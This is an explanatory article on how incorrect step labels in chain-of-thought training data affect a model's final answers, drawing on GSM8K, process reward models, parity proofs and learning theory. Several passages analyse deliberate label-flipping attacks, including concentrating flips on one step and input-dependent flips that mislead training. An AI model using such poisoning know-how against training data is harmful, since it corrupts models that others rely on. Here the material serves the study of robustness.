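# Wrong Step Labels in Chain-of-Thought Training: How They Affect a Model's Final Answers

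## What step-level supervision is and how its labels become wrong

Step-level supervision trains a language model on the intermediate steps of a solution, or on judgements about those steps, as well as on the final answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. One problem asks how many cookies each person eats if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. The worked solution has three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, then 12 × 8 = 96 cookies, then 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each. A separate last line gives the answer, 6.

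The three written steps are the trace, or chain of thought. A developer could discard them and train on only the question and the final answer, 6. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) likens the choice to learning mathematics from a master, either from the results alone or by also watching the work that led to them. Training on the steps usually helps. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model with 6 billion parameters, which means they trained it further. Its accuracy was 5.2% when trained to give the answer with no steps before it, and 20.6% when trained to write the steps first. But each step is also a label that can be wrong, and with its trace the cookie problem has four labels instead of one.

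### What the model learns from each step

Write q for the question, s₁ to s_T for the steps and s_{T+1} for the answer line. The model assigns a probability to each of these given everything before it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters θ so that the labelled text becomes more probable, which means making this loss small:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(s_t | q, s₁, …, s_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T+1

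Real models write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so in practice the sum runs over tokens. Nothing below depends on the difference. Putting the trace before the answer is the most common arrangement, according to Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), whose *Putting on the Thinking Hats* surveys this kind of training. For Beth's cookies the loss has four terms:

−log p(8 | q) − log p(96 | q, 8) − log p(6 | q, 8, 96) − log p(answer 6 | q, 8, 96, 6)

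Only the last of these concerns the answer line. In a trace of 50 steps it would be one term in 51.

The second term has the labelled 8 to the right of its bar, whatever the model itself would have written at step one. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model is trained to predict each step from the labelled earlier steps, never from its own outputs. Kim and Suzuki (2024) give a clear example in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. At every position they feed in the true values of the preceding steps, measure the squared error of the prediction, and add up the errors over all positions. At test time there are no labels, so the model has to build each step on the ones it has generated.

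A step label is therefore both the target at its own position and an input at every later position. If a 4 replaces the 8, all four terms of the loss change, the first because its target is wrong and the other three because their context contains the wrong number.

Teacher forcing has a known weakness called exposure bias, which Kim and Suzuki mention. A model trained only on correct prefixes may perform poorly after making a mistake of its own. Wrong labels complicate this because they are the only wrong prefixes that a teacher-forced model is trained on. What the model learns from them depends on what follows them in the training data.

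### Labels to imitate and labels that grade

The labels discussed so far are step targets, text for the model to reproduce. A step-correctness label instead marks whether a given step is right. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used both kinds in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They fine-tuned a model on the human-written traces in GSM8K and paid people to mark the steps of solutions that the model had written. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more step-correctness labels, 800,000 in total, for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Each label was positive, negative or neutral, with neutral reserved for ambiguous cases such as a valid step that subtly misleads.

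Developers use marks like these to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores the steps of a solution. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues predicts the mark after each step, and the whole solution's score is the product of the predicted probabilities that each step is correct. A developer can then generate many solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest score, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

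A wrong mark therefore affects the final answer less directly. If someone marks Beth's second step as incorrect, the line 12 × 8 = 96 doesn't change, but the grader learns to score a good step low and may later rank a worse solution above a better one. The mark also has only one of the two roles described above, because this PRM can score all the steps in a single pass over the solution text and doesn't need its earlier marks as input to the later ones.

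"Flipping" a label means something different in nearly every study:

- In *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025) prove a theorem about parity, a task in which every step is either +1 or −1, and a flip reverses the sign.
- For *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) flip individual digits in arithmetic traces. In other runs they delete whole lines.
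- The unit in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, by Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), is an equation. They miscalculate its result, swap its operator, use a number from the wrong place or one that appears nowhere in the problem, add an operation, or drop one.
- For a PRM, a flip turns "correct" into "incorrect" or the reverse.

Corruption rates for signs, digits and equations can't be compared directly. A sign has one possible wrong value, a digit has nine, and an equation has an unlimited number. An equation also contains several digits, so corrupting 10% of digits makes far more than 10% of equations wrong.

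### Four ways to spoil the cookie trace

Suppose the 8 in the first step becomes a 4. What happens next is a separate choice that matters a good deal. The last column of the table uses the notation of Misra and colleagues, in which the first number marks the trace as right (1) or wrong (0) and the second marks the answer the same way.

| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Answer line | (trace, answer) |
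|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 × 2 = 8 | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 / 16 = 6 | 6 | (1,1) |
| Local error | 4 × 2 = 4 | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 / 16 = 6 | 6 | (0,1) |
| Propagated error | 4 × 2 = 4 | 12 × 4 = 48 | 48 / 16 = 3 | 3 | (0,0) |
| Wrong trace, right answer | 4 × 2 = 4 | 12 × 4 = 48 | 48 / 16 = 3 | 6 | (0,1) |
| Right trace, wrong answer | 4 × 2 = 8 | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 / 16 = 6 | 3 | (1,0) |

Local and propagated errors differ in when they are introduced. Havrilla and Iyer, who call them static and dynamic noise, generate their traces by running a program. For static noise, they corrupt the text after the program finishes, so the later steps stay unchanged. For dynamic noise, they corrupt a value while the program is running, so everything computed from that value afterwards is wrong.

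The two corruptions train the model to do different things. In the local version, the second term of the loss becomes −log p(96 | q, 4), which rewards the model for writing 96 right after a step that gives 4. The model can do this only by ignoring that step and working from the question. In the propagated version, the same term is −log p(48 | q, 4). Here 48 is the correct product of 12 and 4, and every later step is also correct arithmetic based on a wrong number.

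The propagated and local versions each contain exactly one false equation, so the propagated version looks no worse by that measure. But its final answer makes it look much worse, because it trains the model to answer 3 when the correct answer is 6. We can't tell which of these considerations matters more without experiments.

In the last two versions, the answer doesn't follow from the trace. Misra and colleagues make the (0,1) kind by carrying an error through to the end and then restoring the correct answer, and the (1,0) kind by putting an incorrect answer after an unchanged trace. Both reward the model for an answer that contradicts the last step of the trace. The local error is also a (0,1) case, but its contradiction is between steps one and two, and the answer follows from the last step. "Wrong trace, right answer" covers two different kinds of training example, and readers can't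 tell which kind a study used if it reports only the pair of numbers.

### Where the wrong labels come from

Some labels are wrong because people make mistakes. Human workers wrote the GSM8K solutions, and although Cobbe and colleagues checked them by comparing different workers' answers, they still expected some faulty problems to remain. Marking steps consistently is harder. Some of the annotators hired by Uesato and colleagues agreed so little with the others that the team discarded their marks. Each annotator had to find the first major mistake in a solution. All the steps before it then counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. This saves effort, but an annotator who places the mistake five steps too late labels five incorrect steps as correct.

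Models now write many of the traces that other models train on. Chen and colleagues report that these traces often contain noise, and that a common remedy is to discard any trace whose final answer disagrees with the reference answer. Of the cases in the table, this filter removes the propagated error and the right trace with the wrong answer, even though every step in the latter is good. It keeps the local error and the wrong trace with the right answer. A dataset filtered this way can therefore contain many wrong steps even if it has no wrong answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *EntroCoT* that existing fine-tuning datasets frequently have traces that reach a correct answer through invalid or invented steps.

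Automatic labelling introduces its own errors into step-correctness marks. One popular method, Monte Carlo labelling, has a model finish the solution from a given step several times and judges the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) reports that some marks in a hand-checked sample had to be corrected. The paper also warns that a more lenient threshold for calling a step good can produce wrong positive marks.

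Yin and colleagues name malicious attacks, as well as oversight, as a reason for false step labels. An attacker corrupts labels where they think it will do the most harm, rather than at random, so one dataset can be more dangerous than another with the same number of wrong labels.

### How many labels, and how many traces

Studies measure the amount of corruption in two ways that are easy to confuse. The flip rate, η, is the probability that a wrong label replaces any one step label. The contamination share is the fraction of training examples with at least one corrupted label. If flips are independent, a trace of T steps escapes them all with probability (1−η)^T, so

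contamination share = 1 − (1−η)^T

At a flip rate of 1%, a three-step trace like Beth's has a 3% chance of containing an error, and a 50-step trace has a 39.5% chance. A dataset of 50-step traces can therefore have 99% of its steps labeled correctly while only about 60% of its traces are free of errors. A contamination share of 10% in 50-step traces corresponds to a flip rate of only about 0.2%.

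Assuming that errors are independent is a strong assumption. Havrilla and Iyer avoid it by setting the share of traces that contain any noise separately from the amount of noise within those traces. For example, if half of the digits are flipped in one trace out of ten, 5% of all digits are wrong but 90% of the traces are clean. If each digit instead had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, fewer than 8% of 50-digit traces would be clean.

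Error propagation also increases the share of step values that are wrong. Consider again 50-step traces with a 1% chance of a fresh error at each step. If errors stay local, 1% of step values are wrong. If each step builds on the one before and errors never cancel, an early error makes every later value wrong, and about 22% of all step values differ from the correct ones. In both cases, 39.5% of traces contain at least one error. A corruption percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it counts and whether errors spread.

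### What counts as harm

The harm needs a measure too. End-to-end error is the chance that the trained model's final answer is wrong. Trace error is the chance that anything is wrong in the trace or the answer, so it can never be the smaller of the two. (Uesato and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for faulty steps among solutions that reach the right answer.)

A model's trace and its final answer can often differ in correctness, even when nobody has corrupted the training data. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on a model trained on clean traces of grade-school problems, where a program checked every trace the model wrote. On 4,096 problems that each needed 23 operations, the model gave the right answer after an invalid trace 750 times and a wrong answer after a valid trace 109 times.

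Changing the supervision can also change how often a model makes faulty steps while barely changing how often its final answers are wrong. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on human-written traces got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and a model trained by rewarding only correct final answers got 23.5% wrong. Among the correctly answered problems, the first model made a faulty step in 11.4% and the second in 19.8%. Bad step labels could therefore damage a model's written reasoning while barely affecting its answers. The remaining question is which of the errors in the cookie table change the trained model's final answers, and by how much.

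## A proof for parity: how flipped steps misdirect training

For one artificial task, parity, researchers can prove which wrong steps change a trained model's answers. The input is a row of d bits, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The positions of those k bits are fixed but hidden, and the model has to find them from examples. Suppose d = 16, k = 8, and the hidden positions are 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 14 and 16. A model that has found all eight positions answers every input correctly, but one that has seven of them and a wrong eighth is right only half the time, no better than guessing.

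### Learning from answers alone

Gradient training improves a network by small corrections, each in the direction that lowers its average error fastest. For parity, those corrections contain almost no information about which bits are hidden. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 positions out of 16, and on random inputs the parities of any two different choices agree exactly half of the time. Kim and Suzuki start from a known result that the variance of the training gradient from one hidden set to another is at most F²/N, where N is the number of possible hidden sets and F limits the size of the network's own gradients. For 64 hidden bits out of 128, N is about 2.4 × 10³⁷, so the gradient is practically the same whichever bits are hidden, and a tiny inaccuracy in computing it wipes out the difference.

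The result is weaker for a finite training set, on which two parities agree slightly more or less than half of the time. Kim and Suzuki rule out success within any polynomial number of updates only when the number of examples is exponential in d. With polynomially many examples, their lower bound on the number of updates is a small power of d. The examples contain enough information to find the unknown positions. Each one gives a linear equation in those positions, and Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve such equations, needs only about d examples and d³ operations.

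Ordinary networks also struggle to learn parity without written steps. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to multiply all the bits of an input, on a mixture of examples with and without steps. When 75% of the examples had steps, the models soon learned the task. When such examples were scarce, the models answered without steps and were still guessing after millions of examples. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that even a one-layer transformer can represent parity without steps. But if memory during training is limited, learning parity that way takes a number of examples exponential in k, while learning it with steps takes a number almost linear in the length of the input. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac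 and Shaikh, 2026) gives a bound on the error of an idealized learner. The bound grows linearly with input length if there are steps and exponentially if there are none.

### A tree of two-bit products

Kim and Suzuki's steps form a binary tree. Each step multiplies two earlier values, and the last product is the answer. The example above has seven steps, and their numbering continues from the 16 inputs. The last column of the table gives their values for an input in which bits 2, 5, 7 and 14 are −1 and the other hidden bits are +1.

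| Step | Product | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁₇ | x₂ · x₃ | −1 |
| x₁₈ | x₅ · x₇ | +1 |
| x₁₉ | x₉ · x₁₁ | +1 |
| x₂₀ | x₁₄ · x₁₆ | −1 |
| x₂₁ | x₁₇ · x₁₈ | −1 |
| x₂₂ | x₁₉ · x₂₀ | −1 |
| x₂₃ (the answer) | x₂₁ · x₂₂ | +1 |

The model is a single-layer transformer. To produce a step, it takes a weighted average of all the earlier values and passes the result through a fixed function φ, where φ(0) = −1 and φ(±1) = +1. The weights, called attention, add up to 1 and depend only on position. If the model puts half of its attention on x₂ and half on x₃, the average is 0 when the two bits differ and ±1 when they agree, so the output is their product. Because multiplication is built in, training only has to find which two positions to attend to at each step.

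Before training, every earlier position gets equal attention. The first gradient then depends mainly on three-way products. For the attention that step m pays to position j, the relevant quantity is the average over the training examples of

x_m · x_j · x_α

added up over all the other earlier positions α. If j and α are the two correct inputs of step m, this product is +1 in every example, because x₁₇ · x₂ · x₃ = (x₂x₃)² = 1. Any other choice leaves some random bits over. For instance, x₁₇ · x₂ · x₅ is equal to x₃ · x₅, which averages out to about zero.

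With n examples, an average whose true value is zero still fluctuates by about 1/√n, and each attention weight collects roughly d of these stray products. The real signal stands out only if n is somewhat larger than d², which is the sample size in the theorem. Kim and Suzuki prove that a single large update then moves nearly all the attention to the two correct positions, at every step of the tree at once, and that the final answer's error shrinks towards zero as d grows.

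Teacher forcing lets the model learn the steps simultaneously. It can learn that x₂₁ is the product of x₁₇ and x₁₈ before it can compute either, because the training data include both. In experiments with 32 hidden bits out of 64, a teacher-forced model solved the task over several hundred small updates. A model trained on the same step labels but fed its own outputs improved at the steps but never produced a useful answer, because it can't predict the last product until every step below it is right.

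### One flip, two flips, three flips

Yin and colleagues keep this design, with a slightly different φ, and reverse the signs of some step labels in the training data, leaving the input bits correct. To see how a flip changes the gradient, it's enough to see how it changes the three-way products.

In the table, x₂₁ · x₁₇ · x₁₈ is (−1)(−1)(+1) = +1. If x₁₇ alone has the wrong sign, the product becomes −1, and this example counts against the correct inputs of x₂₁. If x₁₇ and x₂₁ are both wrong, the two flips cancel and the product is +1 again, so the example still trains the model toward the correct inputs even though two of its labels are false. If all three labels are wrong, the product is −1.

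So only an odd number of flips does harm. Let q_m be the share of examples in which one or all three of the labels around step m (the step and its two inputs) have the wrong sign. The average of the correct three-way product falls from 1 to

1 − 2q_m

Yin and colleagues illustrate the counting with three labels that are wrong in 50%, 40% and 60% of the examples. That's an average of 1.5 flips per example, but so many flips occur in pairs in the same example that q_m is only 50%.

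Flips can't cancel everywhere in the tree. The bottom steps are products of input bits, which are always correct, so a flip there has no other flip to cancel it. In any corrupted trace, the lowest flipped label has correct inputs but doesn't equal their product.

For parity, local and propagated errors differ in how many relations between steps they break. A local error at x₁₇ breaks two, the one with x₂ and x₃ below it and the one with x₂₁ above. If the error propagates, x₁₇, x₂₁ and x₂₃ all have the wrong sign, but only the relation between x₁₇ and its inputs breaks, because the steps above are computed correctly from its wrong value.

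Suppose each of the seven steps has an independent 10% chance of a fresh error. If errors propagate, about 40% of the labelled answers are wrong, but the correct three-way product averages 0.8 at every step. If errors stay local, only 10% of the labelled answers are wrong, but the average falls to 0.512 at the three upper steps. This kind of training does better on the data with more wrong answers because it learns each relation separately and treats the answer as one more label.

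### Where the 1/k tolerance comes from

When the training inputs are uniformly random, the theorem takes a simple form. The gradient favours the two correct inputs of step m over any wrong position by about

2(1 − 2q_m) / (m − 1)²

Training succeeds if and only if q_m is below one half at every step, by a margin that may shrink as d grows. A single step that fails this condition is enough to ruin the answer. If half of the x₁₇ labels have the wrong sign, nothing draws attention towards x₂ and x₃, so it stays spread over all 16 positions. The average of these random bits is close to zero, and φ turns it into roughly −1 whatever the input. The model then multiplies this constant into x₂₁ and x₂₃, and its final answer is right half the time.

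Yin and colleagues get their tolerance of O(1/k) from this worst case. With n examples there are (k − 1)n step labels, and n/2 flips on one step are fatal, so the fatal share is

1 / (2(k − 1))

For 8 hidden bits this is 7.1% of all step labels, and for 64 it's 0.8%. These figures hold for uniform inputs and assume that every flip lands on the same step. In the example, 10,000 traces would contain 70,000 step labels. An attacker who flips 5,000 of the x₁₇ labels corrupts 7.1% of the labels and 50% of the traces, and training fails. Random flips at a rate of 10% corrupt 7,000 labels and 52% of the traces, but every step still meets the condition. The flip rate and the share of corrupted traces are therefore not enough to predict whether training will fail.

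An attacker can do more damage with fewer flips by choosing them based on the inputs. The proof treats every wrong three-way product as averaging zero, which is valid if the flips are independent of the input bits. Suppose the attacker wants step 17 to attend to x₁ and x₄ instead of the correct pair, x₂ and x₃. The products x₁ · x₄ and x₂ · x₃ differ in half of the examples, and the attacker flips the x₁₇ label in half of those. The corrupted label then agrees with each product in 75% of the examples. The gradient can't separate the two pairs, although only a quarter of the labels at that step are wrong. Against flips of this sort, the tolerance is half of what the theorem gives.

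### Flips that fall at random

Now let each step label have the wrong sign with probability η, independently of everything else. The four bottom steps take correct input bits, so only one of the three factors can be wrong and the signal is 1 − 2η. At the three upper steps, all three factors can be wrong and each contributes an average of 1 − 2η, so the signal is their product, (1 − 2η)³.

At η = 10%, 1 − 2q_m is 0.8³ = 0.512. Counting the cases gives the same result. Exactly one flip has probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 24.3% and three flips have probability 0.1%, so q_m is 24.4% and 1 − 2q_m is 0.512. For an upper step, a 10% flip rate is as bad as a 24.4% flip rate on its own label with correct inputs.

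| Flip rate η | Signal at x₁₇ to x₂₀ | Signal at x₂₁ to x₂₃ | Effective corruption at x₂₁ to x₂₃ | Examples needed there, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.941 | 2.9% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.512 | 24.4% | 3.8 times |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.216 | 39.2% | 21 times |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.064 | 46.8% | 244 times |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.008 | 49.6% | 15,625 times |

The last column follows from the fluctuations of 1/√n. A signal half as strong needs four times as many examples to stand out.

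The effective corruption stays below 50% for any η below 50%, so with uniform inputs, enough examples and a large enough d, the one-update transformer tolerates any constant rate of random flips below 50%. The 1/k threshold is therefore not a limit on random errors. However, random flips increase the number of examples needed, and that number becomes large well before the signal disappears. At a 40% flip rate, a dataset that was comfortably large with clean labels is almost certainly too small.

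The same flip rate weakens the signal more when each step combines more of the earlier steps, because the exponent is larger. If each step multiplied the running product by one more input bit, only two of the three factors could be wrong, and the signal would be (1 − 2η)².

### Imbalanced inputs, and the claim that chain of thought does worse

Yin and colleagues also report that chain of thought can learn parity worse than direct prediction does. This result concerns the training inputs and has little to do with wrong steps. With probability ρ, all the bits of a training example are uniformly random. Otherwise the example is imbalanced, meaning the hidden bits are all +1 or all −1 and only the rest are random. The test inputs are always uniform.

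Imbalanced examples reveal the hidden positions, because the bits there are always equal. But this also makes the steps useless. Two equal bits have a product of +1, so all seven steps in the tree are +1, and they would be the same if x₂ were paired with x₅ instead of x₃. At ρ = 0 every step in every trace is +1, and training on the tree always fails, even with perfect labels.

The full condition in the theorem covers the flips and the imbalance together. At every step, the gradient has to favour the two correct inputs over two groups of wrong positions. One group consists of positions of the same kind as the correct inputs, meaning input bits for a bottom step and earlier steps for an upper one. Here the advantage is

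2ρ(1 − 2q_m) / (m − 1)²

so the two kinds of damage multiply. If half of the examples are imbalanced and 10% of the labels at a bottom step are wrong, 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original advantage remains.

The formula for the other group, positions of the opposite kind, is longer. Its extra terms all carry a factor of 1 − ρ, so they disappear when the inputs are uniform but can decide the outcome otherwise. For ρ between 0 and 1, Yin and colleagues describe the effect as slower convergence, but their own condition is stricter than that suggests. With perfect labels, d = 128 and k = 64, it fails at the first upper step once about 1.3% of the examples are imbalanced. In those examples the 64 hidden bits all agree, and together they draw more attention than the two earlier steps the model should use.

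The direct learner in the comparison is a one-layer transformer that goes straight from the input to the answer, also in one update. Yin and colleagues prove that it succeeds under two assumptions. A constant share of the training examples must be imbalanced, so that the hidden bits can be identified. The model also needs a different fixed function, cos(πkz/2), which depends on k and converts the average of the k hidden bits into their parity. With eight hidden bits of which one is −1, the average is 6/8, and cos(3π) = −1 is the right answer. This learner has no step labels, so step errors can't affect it. Uniform inputs don't reveal the hidden bits, so the direct learner again faces the difficulty of learning from answers alone, while the tree succeeds. The claim that chain of thought does worse therefore holds for training inputs that reveal the hidden bits and a direct learner built to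 exploit them.

### What happened over many updates

The theorem describes one carefully sized update in the limit of large d. Yin and colleagues also trained the model more conventionally, with 128 input bits, 64 hidden ones and 5,000 passes over the data. They tested seven patterns of flips at each of five values of ρ and ran every combination five times. Uniform inputs gave a lower test loss than any imbalanced setting, except when 40% of the labels at both the first and second steps were wrong, in which case the loss was high even on uniform inputs. Three patterns had errors at steps 33, 34 and 49, which are two inputs and their product. Of these, one pattern of 25% flips did more harm than the other two, as one would expect from the cancellation rule.

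The tolerance in these runs was below 50% and depended on where the flips were. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the size of d, which would have to be astronomically large for the theorem to apply exactly. It also matters whether flips at different steps fall on the same examples. The first two steps are the inputs of step 33, so if the 40% of labels flipped at each step are in the same examples, the relation at step 33 stays intact. If they are in different examples, 80% of the examples contradict that relation, which violates the theorem's condition.

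A high test loss also doesn't necessarily mean wrong answers. The training loss is a squared error, so if 40% of a step's labels are wrong, the guess with the smallest squared error is 0.2 times the true product. The model can produce this guess because its φ is 2|z| − 1 outside a small region around zero. Attention of 0.5 on one correct input and 0.1 on the other, with the rest spread thinly, gives about +0.2 when the two inputs agree and −0.2 when they differ. These outputs have the right sign but a large loss. It is unclear whether training reached this solution, but counting wrong signs would have measured harm better than the loss did.

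### Is the weakness in the data?

A simple algorithm can test how much of the fragility comes from the data. For each step, it goes through all pairs of earlier positions, averages the three-way product over the examples, and keeps the pair with the highest average. In the 16-bit example, it checks 1,211 pairs over the seven steps. Under random flips, the correct pair averages at least (1 − 2η)³ and every wrong pair averages zero, so the algorithm can tolerate any constant η below one half, in line with classical results on random label noise. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the fluctuations, shows that about 380 examples are enough to find the whole tree with 99% probability at η = 10%, and about 1.5 million are enough at η = 40%. With the tree, the algorithm answers every new input correctly, even though 10% or 40% of the answers it learned from were wrong.

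*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for propagated errors. Each step in its traces adds one hidden bit to a running parity and has probability η of introducing a new error that carries over to all later steps. Comparing two neighbouring steps cancels any error they share and leaves a noisy copy of the bit just added. A correlation test can then identify that bit, and for any constant η below one half, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of d. If the hidden bits come in a different order in each trace, even one chosen to make learning harder, the number needed increases by a factor of about k.

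The labelled answers in such data can be practically worthless. After k steps, the chance that the last value is wrong is

½(1 − (1 − 2η)^k)

With 64 hidden bits and η = 25%, the probability that a final answer is correct differs from one half by only 2⁻⁶⁵. Someone who checked only the answers would conclude that the dataset was pure noise, but its steps are enough to recover the hidden bits exactly.

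The concentrated attack also does less damage to a more flexible learner. Suppose every x₁₇ label has the wrong sign. The one-update transformer fails completely, because q₁₇ is 100% and its φ can only produce a product with a plus sign. But the labels are as informative as before. A learner that could attach a minus sign would find x₁₇ = −x₂ · x₃ and x₂₁ = −x₁₇ · x₁₈, and the two minus signs would cancel in the final answer.

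If a random half of the x₁₇ labels are wrong, they contain no information. But the labels of x₂₁ are still correct, and x₂₁ = x₂ · x₃ · x₁₈. An algorithm that tried three positions at a time would find this relation and could skip step 17. The theorem's threshold is low because its training procedure has to learn every step from exactly two positions with a plus sign. Only the last step can't be bypassed this way, because if half of the answer labels are random, there is no later step from which to infer the correct answer.

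Parity is unusually easy to learn correctly from inputs that contain errors. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on inputs with randomly flipped bits and labels computed from the original bits. The same happens at an upper step in the tree when the steps below it contain errors. On a parity of 4 hidden bits out of 20, many runs failed, but some transformers learned the correct rule, and transformers did so more often than LSTMs, an older type of network. On randomly chosen functions of a few bits, the transformers typically learned a wrong rule, even though their predictions on the noisy data were close to the best possible.

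The reason is that the best rule for noisy inputs is still parity when the true function is parity, but for most functions it is a different and often simpler rule. Suppose a step should output 1 only if three earlier bits are all 1, and each of those bits is flipped with probability 30%. When all three bits are 1 in the training data, the chance that none was flipped is 0.7³, or 34%, so the best prediction is 0, as it is in every other case. A model trained on this data does best by always answering 0, and more examples won't change that.

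## What general learning theory says about noisy steps

General learning theory applies to any class of rules, while the proof for parity covers only one task and one way of training. The theory's oldest results on wrong labels date from the 1980s, but they concern single labels, and most recent theorems about whole traces assume that every trace is correct.

### Random flips of single labels

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the usual framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown rule from a known class labels randomly drawn inputs. The learner sees some of these labeled examples and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a hypothesis whose error on new inputs is at most ε.

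Now let each label be wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. Angluin and Laird analysed this case in 1988, and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, goes through the proof. A hypothesis with true error R disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η)R

At η = 10%, a perfect hypothesis disagrees with 10% of the labels, and one with a true error of 5% disagrees with 14%. At η = 40%, the figures are 40% and 41%. For any η below one half the better hypothesis still has fewer disagreements, so the learner can simply pick the one with the fewest. But the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η, and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. For a class of |H| hypotheses,

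m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough. Compared with the same formula at η = 0, that's 1.56 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. (Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².)

At these two flip rates, the upper steps of the parity tree needed 3.8 and 15,625 times as many examples. These factors are the cubes of 1.56 and 25 because each upper step has two noisy inputs as well as a noisy output.

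Real annotators make more mistakes on hard items than on easy ones. Such uneven flip rates, called Massart noise, can make a less accurate hypothesis match the labels better than a more accurate one. Suppose labels are wrong 40% of the time on hard inputs and never on easy ones. A hypothesis that fails on 5% of inputs, all hard, disagrees with the labels only 1 percentage point more often than the correct rule does. One that fails on 2% of inputs, all easy, disagrees 2 points more often, so the learner ranks the first hypothesis higher even though it is wrong more often. The correct rule still has the fewest disagreements, so this matters mainly when the hypothesis class doesn't contain it or there is too little data to identify it.

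### Flips that someone chooses

Suppose chance decides which labels can be tampered with, but an attacker decides whether to flip each of them. Diochnos gives a proof, due to Sloan, that the learner needs no more examples than under random flips, where all of these labels are flipped. Each label the attacker leaves alone reduces the correct rule's disagreements with the data by one. It reduces a bad hypothesis's disagreements by at most one, so the correct rule's lead never shrinks.

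The picture changes if the attacker can replace the input too. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can then guarantee an error below ε once the attacker controls a share of

ε / (1 + ε)

of the examples, which is 4.8% for ε = 5%. Their argument needs only two inputs, u and v, and two candidate rules that agree on u and disagree on v. Let u make up 95% of the inputs and v the other 5%. Out of 2,100 examples, the attacker gets to replace 100 and turns each into a v with the wrong label. Among the remaining 2,000 there are, on average, 1,900 examples of u and 100 of v with the right label. The learner therefore sees v about 200 times, half the time with each label, and it would see exactly the same mixture if the other rule were the correct one. Whatever it concludes about v, it's wrong under one of the two rules, and an error on v alone is an error of 5%. More data doesn't help, because the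 two mixtures stay identical.

An attacker who can also choose which examples to corrupt needs to corrupt even fewer, and doesn't have to change the inputs. Diochnos illustrates this with rules that depend only on how many 1s a bit string contains. The attacker picks a set of counts that covers slightly more than ε of all inputs and flips just over half of the labels there. A learner that minimises disagreements then gets all of those inputs wrong, although the attacker has flipped little more than ε/2 of all labels, or 2.5% for ε = 5%. The O(1/k) tolerance for parity rests on the same arithmetic, except that the attacker flips half the labels of a single step. If the examples are picked at random and η is below one half, the attacker can't flip most of the labels in any such group, given enough data.

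It isn't obvious which of these theorems applies to a step label. Changing a step leaves the question intact, which suggests Sloan's mild result. But under teacher forcing, the changed step is also an input for every later step, so inputs are corrupted too, as in Kearns and Li's argument. Their 4.8% is a limit on what a learner can guarantee against the worst attacker, and careless annotators are unlikely to make such well-targeted errors.

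### Whole traces, if they are clean

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues introduced a general model of learning from traces in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025). A generator f takes a string of symbols and outputs the next one. The learner appends that symbol to the string and applies f again, until there are T new symbols. These symbols are the trace, and the last one is the answer. The same f produces every symbol, just as a language model uses the same parameters at every position.

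A training example contains either the whole trace or only its last symbol. End-to-end error, which counts mistakes only in the last symbol, can't exceed trace error, which counts a mistake in any symbol, so a guarantee on trace error also covers the answer. Several papers prove their results this way. This standard may be stricter than a user needs, since a generator can reach the right answer through a different trace.

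When traces are clean, long ones are little harder to learn than short ones, even though each extra symbol is another chance to fail. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues showed that the number of training examples needed grows at most with the logarithm of the trace length, T. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* removed even that dependence for binary symbols and any class of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a class can produce. The sharpest result, from Li (2026) in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, is that in the worst case, getting a whole trace right takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict a single next symbol. When training uses only final answers, the number of examples needed can grow at almost any rate up to linear in T.

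Li's learner is impractical because it has to build an enormous graph for each new question. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, get nearly the same guarantee with a simple method. They train several generators on random resamples of the data and take a majority vote on every symbol. A single generator that fits all the training traces may still make a mistake somewhere in a new one, and in the worst case its trace error grows with log T. But on most questions the majority is right at every step, even if different generators err at different steps.

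All of these theorems assume that one generator in the class produced every symbol of every training trace. A learner can then discard any generator that contradicts a single training symbol. If the data contains wrong steps, this procedure discards the correct generator too. At a flip rate of 1%, about 40% of 50-step traces contain at least one wrong step, and one such trace is enough to rule out the correct generator.

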